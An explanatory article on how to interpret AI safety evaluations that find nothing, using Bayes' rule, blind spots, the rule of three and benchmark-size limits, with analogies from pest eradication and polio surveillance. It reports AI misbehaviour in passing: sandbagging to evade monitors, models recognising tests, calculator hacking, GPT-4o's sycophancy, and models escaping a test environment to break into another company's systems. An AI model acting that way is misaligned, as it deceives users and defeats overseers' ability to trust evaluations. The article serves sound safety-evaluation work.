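# Deciding What to Do About AI Systems When Tests Can Miss Dangerous Capabilities or Failures

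## What has to be decided when a test can miss a danger?

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer tests it for abilities or behavior that could cause serious harm, and outside bodies sometimes test it too. They may check whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network, or how often it deceives users. Developers act on the results. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards even for internal use of a model as capable in cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra.

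A test that finds a dangerous ability shows that the system can do at least what it did in the test, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes as a lower bound. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the danger may be absent or the test may have missed it. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. A conservation team faces the same problem when it has trapped no rats on an island for a month and has to decide whether to call the island clear, knowing that traps miss rats.

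### Capabilities and failures

The word *hazard* covers two different things. One is a dangerous capability, something harmful that the system can do or help a person do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so an impressive score is not enough. A system either has such a capability or lacks it, and it can be dangerous without misbehaving, since it may obey a malicious user.

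The other kind of hazard is a failure, which happens on some uses of the system and not on others. Its failure rate, q, is the probability that it happens on any one use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured a failure that OpenAI staff call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.4 did this about 35 times per 100,000 conversations. The researchers had forecast fewer than two before they looked at the real figures. No test can show that q is exactly zero, so testers ask whether it is below a rate they can tolerate, rather than only whether the hazard is present.

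The line between capabilities and failures is not sharp, because models succeed at hard tasks on some attempts and not on others. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a capability as a success rate too. It is still useful to say that a model has or lacks a capability, since an attacker who can retry all week may need only one success. But any claim that a capability is present or absent needs a threshold, such as at least one success in a given number of attempts with given tools.

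### The four outcomes

Whatever the hazard, a single test can end in four ways.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Test finds the hazard** | Detection, probability s | False alarm, probability f |
| **Test does not find it** | Miss, probability 1 − s | True all-clear, probability 1 − f |

The *sensitivity*, s, is the probability that the test finds the hazard when it is present. Some other fields call it the detection probability. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the test reports a hazard when none is present. A *clean result* is any outcome in the bottom row. The tester sees only the row, so they can't tell whether a clean result means the hazard is absent or the test missed it.

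Measuring s requires a *positive control*, a system known to have the hazard. Testers run the test on it and record how often the test detects the hazard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. Without that rate, nobody can judge how much a clean result means. The false alarm rate is harder to measure because testers need a system that is truly free of the hazard. It still matters, because a test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones can't distinguish between them, despite its high sensitivity.

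Both errors can occur in one exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two that performed below their real ability on certain tests and three that were harmless but had odd habits, such as using many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers and was not allowed to train the models. It missed one of the two underperformers and flagged all three harmless models. An alarm from that team was therefore no reason to suspect a model of underperforming, though five models are far too few to estimate error rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

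### Why a test misses

A miss can come about in four ways, and the remedy for one often does nothing for another.

The simplest reason a test can miss a danger is **too few trials**. Williams and colleagues test a new model by taking real past conversations and having the model write the next reply. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once, which is the test's sensitivity to that failure, is about 9.5%. A product that handled a billion conversations would produce the failure about 100 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same problem, that a model may give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

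**Weak elicitation** is the second. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Much of that effort now takes the form of computing, which testers cap by limiting how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may process in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a simulated cyberattack exercise called The Last Ones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested could complete the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded every model as unable to complete it.

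The price of a run does not seem to be the main obstacle. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average run under a cap of 50 million tokens at around $10, although the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. A bigger token budget does not always reveal more. On a health benchmark, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Bigger budgets help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as writing code or attacking a network, and some of the most worrying capabilities are of that kind.

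Third, **the test may not cover the danger**. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing. The standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but none of the tests required before launch tracked sycophancy. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed that against the good results and launched. More trials of the existing tests would not have changed the results much, because those tests measured other things.

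The last possibility is **a system that hides the hazard**. A model that performs below its real ability on a test is usually said to be *sandbagging*. The model need not be scheming. Taylor and colleagues note that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for instance if shallow training meant to remove a dangerous skill only suppresses it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra contains the clearest recent example: when OpenAI's testers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught. Because the testers had told it to do this, the result is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. To underperform only on tests, a model must be able to recognise them, which looks easy. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least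 98.9% of those from every group of traditional evaluations, against about 5% of real conversations.

Hiding also creates a circularity that the other causes don't. Google DeepMind had argued, partly from a model's poor results on tests, that the model was incapable of *scheming*, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on those tests deliberately, so the argument assumes the incapacity it is meant to show. The objection applies less to a weak model, which would probably reveal what it was doing, than to a model like Astra.

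Of the four causes, only a shortage of trials can be fixed by repeating the same test. A run that stops at 10 million tokens will miss an attack that takes 30 million, however many times it is repeated. A *persistent miss* is a hazard that one kind of test will fail to find however often the tester repeats it, so finding it requires a different kind of test. For example, Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model in the auditing game on a single correct worked answer from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

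### What the developer can do, and what mistakes cost

Releasing the model and holding it back are the two plainest choices. In practice developers have others.

Developers can release the model with safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra, adding stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and monitoring for all use of the model with tools. They can also limit the release to a few users. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and kept testing in the meantime. Or they can test again before deciding anything, which takes time and money and occasionally causes harm itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

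Finally, they can release the model and keep watching. This worked tolerably well with GPT-4o. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Watching helps only if the people doing it can act on what they find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as requiring people both to monitor a system and to intervene, with enough understanding to see when they should and enough control to do it. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, has given up most of that control because it cannot call back the copies.

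In all of these choices, reducing the risk of releasing a dangerous system raises the risk of needlessly holding back a safe one. Holding back a safe model deprives users of it, including people who defend software against attack. CSIS stresses that the skills that make a model good at breaking into software also help people repair it. But the developer can end a needless delay by releasing the model, while the damage from releasing a dangerous one may continue after the developer withdraws it, and falls largely on people who had no say in the decision.

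The *loss ratio*, L, is the loss from releasing a dangerous system divided by the loss from needlessly holding back a safe one. It depends on the hazard. L might be modest for an overly flattering chatbot that the developer can replace within days, and is presumably much larger for a model that can attack well-protected networks unaided. Kaur works through the case of a regulator who sets it at 100. Nobody has measured that figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could. It reflects the decision-maker's judgment of how much worse one error is than the other, and two reasonable people may well choose differently.

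### A running example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and worries that it can carry out a serious network attack by itself. The developer's *belief*, b, is the probability that the hazard is present given the evidence so far. Before any test, b is 0.20. The test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and no false alarms, and the loss ratio is 100. These numbers are made up for illustration.

Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the capability. The test would find it in 14 of them and miss it in 6. The other 80 would all come back clean. The developer's one model has just come back clean, so it is either one of the 80 without the capability or one of the 6 that the test missed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, uses these counts to give a new probability that the model has the capability. The example assumes that the test never raises a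 false alarm. That is reasonable for a capability of this sort, because people can inspect a successful attack and confirm that it happened, but it would be a poor assumption for detecting sandbagging, as the auditing game showed. The sensitivity of 0.70 is also an assumption, and measured values for AI tests vary a great deal.

The example also assumes that the model does not change after the test. That is true of a *frozen* system, where the hazard is either present or absent and only new evidence can change the belief. But developers retrain many AI products, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools, while users find new uses for them. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than it changed from that model to the next, though the instructions also changed during that time, which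 makes the comparison less clear. Even a model whose weights never change can become more dangerous as outsiders find better ways to train it further or build better software around it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes this point about openly released models. In such cases a hazard can appear after a test has correctly found none. The probability that this happens in any one period is the *arrival rate*, λ, and when λ is above zero, the belief that the hazard is present can rise without any new tests.

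## How much should a clean result lower the estimate of danger?

In the running example, 86 of every 100 such models would test clean, and 6 of those 86 would have the capability. A clean result therefore lowers the developer's estimated probability that the model can carry out the attack from 0.20 to 6/86, or 0.070. This reduction of about two thirds is useful, but it still leaves roughly a one in fourteen chance that the model has the capability.

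The same counting works for any numbers. Clean results come from dangerous systems that the test missed, with probability b(1 − s), and from safe systems that raised no false alarm, with probability (1 − b)(1 − f). The new belief is the dangerous systems' share of the total:

new belief = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

This is Bayes' rule for a clean result. It becomes simpler in *odds*, the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A belief of 0.20 is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

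new odds = old odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the hazard is present divided by its probability if the hazard is absent. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and no false alarms, the ratio is 0.3, so one clean result takes the odds from 0.25 to 0.075, which is a belief of 0.070 again. A second independent clean result multiplies the odds by 0.3 again and brings the belief to 0.022. Five such results in total bring it to 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,650. Independence is a strong assumption here, because it means that a dangerous system that one test misses is no more likely than any other dangerous system to be missed by the next.

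Now suppose the test also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models. This hardly changes the effect of a clean result. The multiplier becomes 0.3/0.95, or 0.316, and one clean result leaves a belief of 0.073. But a positive result no longer proves that the hazard is there. Of 100 models, the test would flag 14 dangerous ones and 4 safe ones, so a flagged model is dangerous with probability 14/18, or 0.78. If the developer had started from a belief of 0.02, the same positive result would raise it only to 0.22, and most alarms would be false.

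A much higher false alarm rate would weaken clean results too. Kaur compares two hypothetical red-team campaigns, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully. Both succeed against 90% of dangerous models, but the first also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the second against 85%. One failed attempt by the first campaign lowers the odds of danger ninefold, while five failed attempts by the second lower them less than eightfold.

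A developer also cannot expect a test to lower the estimate of danger on average. In the original example, the test has a 14% chance of raising the estimate to 1 and an 86% chance of lowering it to 0.070. Weighted by their chances, these average to 0.20, the same as the estimate before the test. A clean result is reassuring only because the test might have found danger, so a developer who already knows that a test will come back clean learns nothing by running it.

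### The probability of absence

People who eradicate pests have used this arithmetic for years, usually from the other end, asking how probable it is that the pest is gone. A popular rule of thumb is to declare an animal pest eradicated after two years without a sighting, whether or not anyone looked hard. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, review a more careful method. It combines the sensitivity of the surveillance with the *prior*, the probability of absence before the surveillance began. If there are no false sightings,

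probability of absence = prior / [prior + (1 − prior)(1 − sensitivity)]

This is Bayes' rule again, and the result is one minus the belief in danger. In the running example, one clean test raises it from a prior of 0.80 to 0.93.

Ramsey and colleagues use two identical islands to explain why a prior is needed. Managers put out poisoned bait for rats on both islands, covering all of one but leaving large gaps on the other. They then search both equally hard and find no rats. They should be more confident that the fully baited island is rat-free, because that was more likely before the search. As an invented example, suppose the prior probabilities that the islands are rat-free are 0.9 and 0.5, and the search would find surviving rats 70% of the time. After the search, the probabilities rise to 0.97 and 0.77.

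Turned around, the formula gives the surveillance needed to reach a target:

required sensitivity = 1 − [prior / (1 − prior)] × [(1 − target) / target]

Ramsey and colleagues calculate that, with a prior of 0.9, a search needs a sensitivity of 0.53 to reach 95% confidence and 0.91 to reach 99%. A search can therefore miss survivors almost half the time and still support 95% confidence, but to support 99% it must rarely miss them. The developer in the running example, who starts from 0.80, would need a sensitivity of 0.96 to be 99% sure. One test can't reach that sensitivity, but three independent tests could.

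A test's sensitivity, meaning its chance of detecting a hazard that is present, depends on the size of the hazard. Henderson, Charlton and colleagues (2025), in *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore*, estimated whether an invasive ant was gone from an Australian town, starting from a prior probability of 50%. Their surveillance had a 57% chance of finding the ants if one nest remained and a 98% chance if five did. Finding no ants therefore meant a 70% probability that the town was free of even one nest and a 98% probability that it was free of an infestation of five. For an AI capability, the equivalent of size is the success rate at which a system counts as having the capability.

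Confidence also falls when several claims must all be true. Ramsey and colleagues consider ten zones, each declared free of a pest with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one zone still has the pest is 40%. A developer who clears a model of ten separate dangers, each with 95% confidence, faces a similar problem, although dangerous abilities tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that all ten are absent.

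Nigeria's polio surveillance is a rare case where we learned afterwards whether such a calculation was right. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, applied the formula in retrospect to two long periods without a detection of wild poliovirus. After 23 clean months from July 2014, it gave an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus. In July 2016 the virus was detected in the north-eastern state of Borno, having circulated unseen the whole time. For August 2020, after a longer period without a detection, the formula gave 98%, and the virus has not reappeared since. Both answers fit what happened, but two outcomes are a weak test, and an 85% forecast would have fitted either result in 2016.

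An earlier study that Nightingale and colleagues describe is more worrying. Using data to March 2015, it estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated, and a more than 99% probability that a case would be detected by the end of the year if it had not. No case was detected, so putting those two numbers into the formula at the start of 2016 would have given a probability of at least 99.8% that the virus was gone. It reappeared about seven months later. The 84% was a sensible starting point, but the 99% was probably too high because the study had allowed only crudely for gaps in surveillance.

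### Misses that repetition does not fix

Suppose that the developer's test has a blind spot and misses 20% of dangerous systems on every run. In the other 80%, each run has an 87.5% chance of finding the hazard. The test's average sensitivity is still 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70, so the first clean result has the same effect as before, but later clean results affect the estimate differently in the two cases.

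| Clean results in a row | Belief if misses are independent | Belief if 20% of dangerous systems are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.048 |
| Any larger number | falls towards 0 | stays at 0.048 |

After n clean results, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125ⁿ. The second term soon becomes negligible and leaves 0.20, so the odds of danger cannot fall below the prior odds of 0.25 times 0.20, which is 0.05, or a probability of about 0.048. After five clean results, a developer who wrongly assumes the results are independent will think the danger is nearly 80 times less likely than it is.

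Repeating the same test adds less evidence each time. Of every 100 dangerous systems, the first run misses 30, including 20 that the test cannot detect. A second run on those 30 finds fewer than 9, so the test's sensitivity drops from 70% to 29%. A third run, on the systems missed twice, has a sensitivity of about 5%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule for medical tests: if two tests tend to agree more often than they would by chance, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

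Blind spots of this kind are common outside AI. Ecologists count bears with hair traps, which snag fur that can identify the animal. *Balancing Precision and Risk* cites a study of bears wearing GPS collars in which the traps missed about 37% of the bears that encountered them. One male went undetected despite having been near 17 traps. The traps were especially likely to miss bears that people had caught before, and the researchers had a better chance of detecting these bears by collecting hair from trees that bears rub against.

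Switching methods helps in the running example too. Suppose the developer has reached the floor of 0.048 and then runs a different kind of test, one that would find half of the systems invisible to the first. If it comes back clean, belief falls to 0.024, which is lower than any number of repeats of the old test could bring it. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* similarly advises doctors that a different test confirms a positive screening result more reliably than a repeat of the first, because whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again.

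Independent trials of an AI system are hard to count. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Even then, operators who all stop at the same computing limit can miss the same capabilities or failures. And if a model follows a single policy whenever it recognises a test, the results of all those tests depend on that policy, however many the testers run.

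Testers can look for blind spots by running a test several times on each of their positive controls. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a similar check for medical tests, comparing repeated results with those expected under independence. If runs of the developer's test were independent, the second run would catch 70% of the controls that the first had missed. A figure nearer 29% would indicate a blind spot. This check should be easier with AI systems than with patients, because testers can restart a model from exactly the same state. But it only covers the kinds of hiding that testers thought to build into the controls.

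Even a small blind spot matters. If the test could never detect just 1% of dangerous systems, no number of clean results could bring the estimated probability of danger below 0.0025, about four times the 0.0006 that five independent clean results seem to give. Ruling out a blind spot that small takes a good deal of knowledge about the test.

### Where the starting belief comes from

The running example assumes a prior of 0.20. Ramsey and colleagues list three ways to get a prior for whether a pest has been eradicated: ask experts, look at how similar eradications turned out, or simulate the killing of the pest. The second is the most attractive because past attempts have been recorded. A database of island eradications lists just over 1,550 attempts, 1,081 of them successful, so someone who knew nothing else about an island might start with a probability of about 0.7 that an eradication there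 had succeeded.

Nothing as good exists for AI. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach various milestones and became an audit of the data. Few records linked a system's abilities to the computing power behind it, benchmarks changed between versions, and many of the observations came from a few sources. A developer therefore has to estimate a prior from weaker evidence.

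The obvious starting point for the estimate is the record of earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI decided to plan as though every new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its policy. In effect, it declined to start from a low prior, though it gave no probability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more formal method, which trains a statistical model on trials of how much older models helped people do harm, then forecasts a new model's effect from its scores on cheap benchmarks. New human trials would be used only for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a set threshold. But if developers tested the older models with the same blind spot, the record will make the new model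 look safer than it is.

**Scaling trends**, which relate performance to the size and training of models, are of limited help in setting a prior because abilities often don't grow smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 ordinary language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On others, performance was noisy, got worse with scale, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. In the last case, results from weaker models would give no warning of the rise, so a prior based on them could be too low.

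**Related abilities** are more promising. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability score to account for its results on 38 benchmarks. The score explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one general factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. So if a model is excellent at everything else, evaluators should start with a fairly high prior that it has the ability in question, and treat a clean result with some suspicion. However, both results describe scores already collected, and Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at coding than its general score implied, probably because Anthropic trained its models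 with coding in mind. A developer that trains a model heavily on security work should expect a similar exception.

**Expert judgement** can draw on all of this, but its record in biology is not encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

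Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to mid-2025 language models would complete all three. The actual figure was 5.2%, slightly lower than in the group that had only the internet. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

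These errors don't contradict each other, because answering questions about laboratory work and helping a novice do it are different abilities. But since the errors run in opposite directions, always raising expert estimates, or always lowering them, would not correct both. They also make it important to specify exactly which hazard a prior is about.

### The objection that priors are arbitrary

Two careful people could read all that evidence and arrive at priors of 0.05 and 0.50. The critic says that if the conclusion depends on whose prior is used, the formula only makes an opinion look more rigorous than it is.

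A prior of 0.5 may be fine as a precaution, but it isn't neutral. Henderson and colleagues used it for the ants to represent having no knowledge, and *Combining information from surveys of several species* did the same for a tapeworm that nobody had ever recorded in Sweden, Finland or Norway. A developer who applied 0.5 separately to ten unrelated hazards would be assuming, before any test, that the chance of the model having none of them was about 1 in 1,000.

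Default priors can also be too optimistic. A common default for an unknown failure rate treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this default can give dangerously optimistic answers when few or no failures have been observed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that data usually outweigh the prior eventually, but that a handful of failures, or none, is too little data to do so.

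A better reply is to report the evidence separately from the opinion. Kaur proposes that developers publish both the likelihood ratio of each clean result and the prior odds they used, so that readers who disagree with the prior can substitute their own. For the test in the running example, the results would be as follows.

| Prior belief in danger | After one clean result | After five independent clean results | Lowest possible with a 20% blind spot |
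|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.0006 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.0024 | 0.17 |

If the tests are independent, even the most worried of the three readers ends up with an estimate below a quarter of one percent. The readers never come close to agreeing when the tests have a blind spot, however much testing the developer does. Publishing the ratio therefore only partly answers the critic, because the ratio depends on the sensitivity and the size of the blind spot, which can be as contestable as the prior. Developers don't yet routinely publish even the underlying data. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and nothing that would let a reader judge whether the trials were independent.

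Analysts can also report the answer for a range of priors. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence* did this for Argentine ants and got a probability of eradication of 0.943 with one prior and above 0.95 with all the others. The choice of prior hardly mattered in that case because there had been so much surveillance.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, take the idea further for safety-critical software. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic conclusion. For a hazard that is either present or absent, this means using the highest prior in the range. A developer who could defend any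 prior from 0.05 to 0.50 would have to report 0.23 after one clean result. The developer still has to justify the range, and Salako and Muhammad note that the assumption of independent trials needs the same scrutiny, since small departures from it can change the answer substantially. But if the most pessimistic figure is low enough to justify release, nobody needs to agree on a single prior.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi avoid priors altogether by treating the absence of a capability as a hypothesis test. The test calculates how often a model that succeeds at some unacceptable rate would produce results this clean, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. However, the person deciding on release also needs to know how likely the model is to be dangerous, which the test doesn't measure.

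## How many clean trials are needed to rule out a rare failure?

A model that fails once in every 100 uses will often get through a short test without failing. Each trial has a 99% chance of coming back clean, so 50 independent trials all come back clean about 60% of the time. In general, if the failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The test's sensitivity to that failure is the probability of seeing it at least once in n trials, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The 0.70 in the running example is the sensitivity of 120 independent attempts at an attack that the model can carry out one time in 100.

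Testers usually need the calculation in the other direction. They have n clean trials and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. A common convention is to reject any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and for small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

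q ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials with no failures, and about 0.1% after 3,000. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who worried that doctors read too much into small studies with no bad outcomes.

The bound's "95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above 3/n would get through n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since that probability would depend on a prior.

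Carmakers do the same calculation with distance instead of trials. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through an international standard's example of an automatic emergency brake, which must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If humans cause one such collision every B kilometres on average, a test fleet has to drive about 3B kilometres without braking needlessly to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the brake meets this limit. For more automated cars, the same calculation gives distances that no test fleet could feasibly cover. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed shortcuts and found none that could fully replace road testing.

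### A low bound is not zero

No number of clean trials can bring the upper bound on the failure rate to zero. Ten thousand clean conversations are consistent with a model that never fails, but also with one that fails three times in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 failures over a billion conversations. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

This matters for capabilities as well as failures. Suppose the developer in the running example counts the model as able to carry out the attack only if it succeeds, on average, at least once in 100 attempts. If the only alternative is a model that can't do it at all, 299 clean independent attempts lower the developer's belief that the model has the capability from 0.20 to 0.012. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would pass that test 97% of the time, and an attacker with an automated setup might well make 10,000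 attempts. The developer therefore has to base the threshold on how many attempts an attacker or a large population of users could make, rather than on what is convenient to test.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials various claims need.

| What the clean run has to achieve | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
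| The odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The top row gives the exact result that the rule of three approximates. The other two rows need more trials than one might expect because they compare the dangerous model with an acceptable model that also fails, but half as often. A clean run would be much stronger evidence if the acceptable model never failed, but hardly any real model has a failure rate of exactly zero. How far the odds have to fall depends on the loss ratio.

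### The most that a clean benchmark can show

With dangerous and acceptable failure rates in hand, the multiplier on the odds after n clean trials is

[(1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 520 harmful requests. If a dangerous model complies with 0.1% of such requests and an acceptable one with 0.05%, a clean run multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.77. In the running example, that would lower the developer's probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.16, which barely justifies the effort. No other result on those 520 requests could be more reassuring, and regrading or regrouping the answers doesn't help. Kaur calls this limit an *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds when the testing budget is fixed.

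Because of the ceiling, a clean run on a budget of 100,000 trials can halve the odds of danger only if the dangerous failure rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur advises basing the safety claim on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't say that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has good estimates of the rates. Whether a failure is too rare to test also depends on how it is defined. A grader who counts borderline answers as failures will record a higher rate, which may be high enough to test.

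Kaur also concludes, against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, that a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one failure whenever the dangerous rate is above about 0.13%. This assumes the acceptable rate is half the dangerous rate. If the dangerous rate is 1%, a dangerous model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a run with one failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous about sevenfold. A run with none lowers them about fourteenfold. At a dangerous rate of 0.1%, one failure raises the odds by about half and is stronger evidence than a clean run. If the question is whether the model can produce some harmful output at all, one reproducible example practically settles it, while a clean run provides almost no evidence.

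Kaur then checks eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items, against these standards. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would get through without a failure less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to meet that standard for a model with a 0.1% failure rate. Such a model would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and through StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

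Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. If a developer halves a 1% failure rate, AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and even the largest suite has only a 59% chance. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur uses only the size of each suite and assumes the failure rates, because published estimates are sparse. The figures therefore depend less on the suites themselves than they appear to. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges all this, and says that other plausible rates would change the exact percentages but not the conclusions about 1% and 0.01%.

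A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones gives stronger evidence without more prompts. The better of the two hypothetical red-team campaigns described earlier succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt by this campaign is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. Those percentages are invented, but hiring better attackers still looks like a much cheaper way to learn about rare harms than writing longer lists of prompts.

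### When trials are not independent or not representative

All of this arithmetic assumes independent trials. Benchmark authors often write a few templates and then produce many variants of each, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle its siblings safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts is then worth about 153 independent ones, and the 299 trials in the table become 1,017. Kaur warns that this is a rough correction, and that a proper bound should come from a statistical model of the families themselves.

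It can be hard to tell what counted as a trial in a published test. For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. That rate is needed for a decision about release because users receive individual responses.

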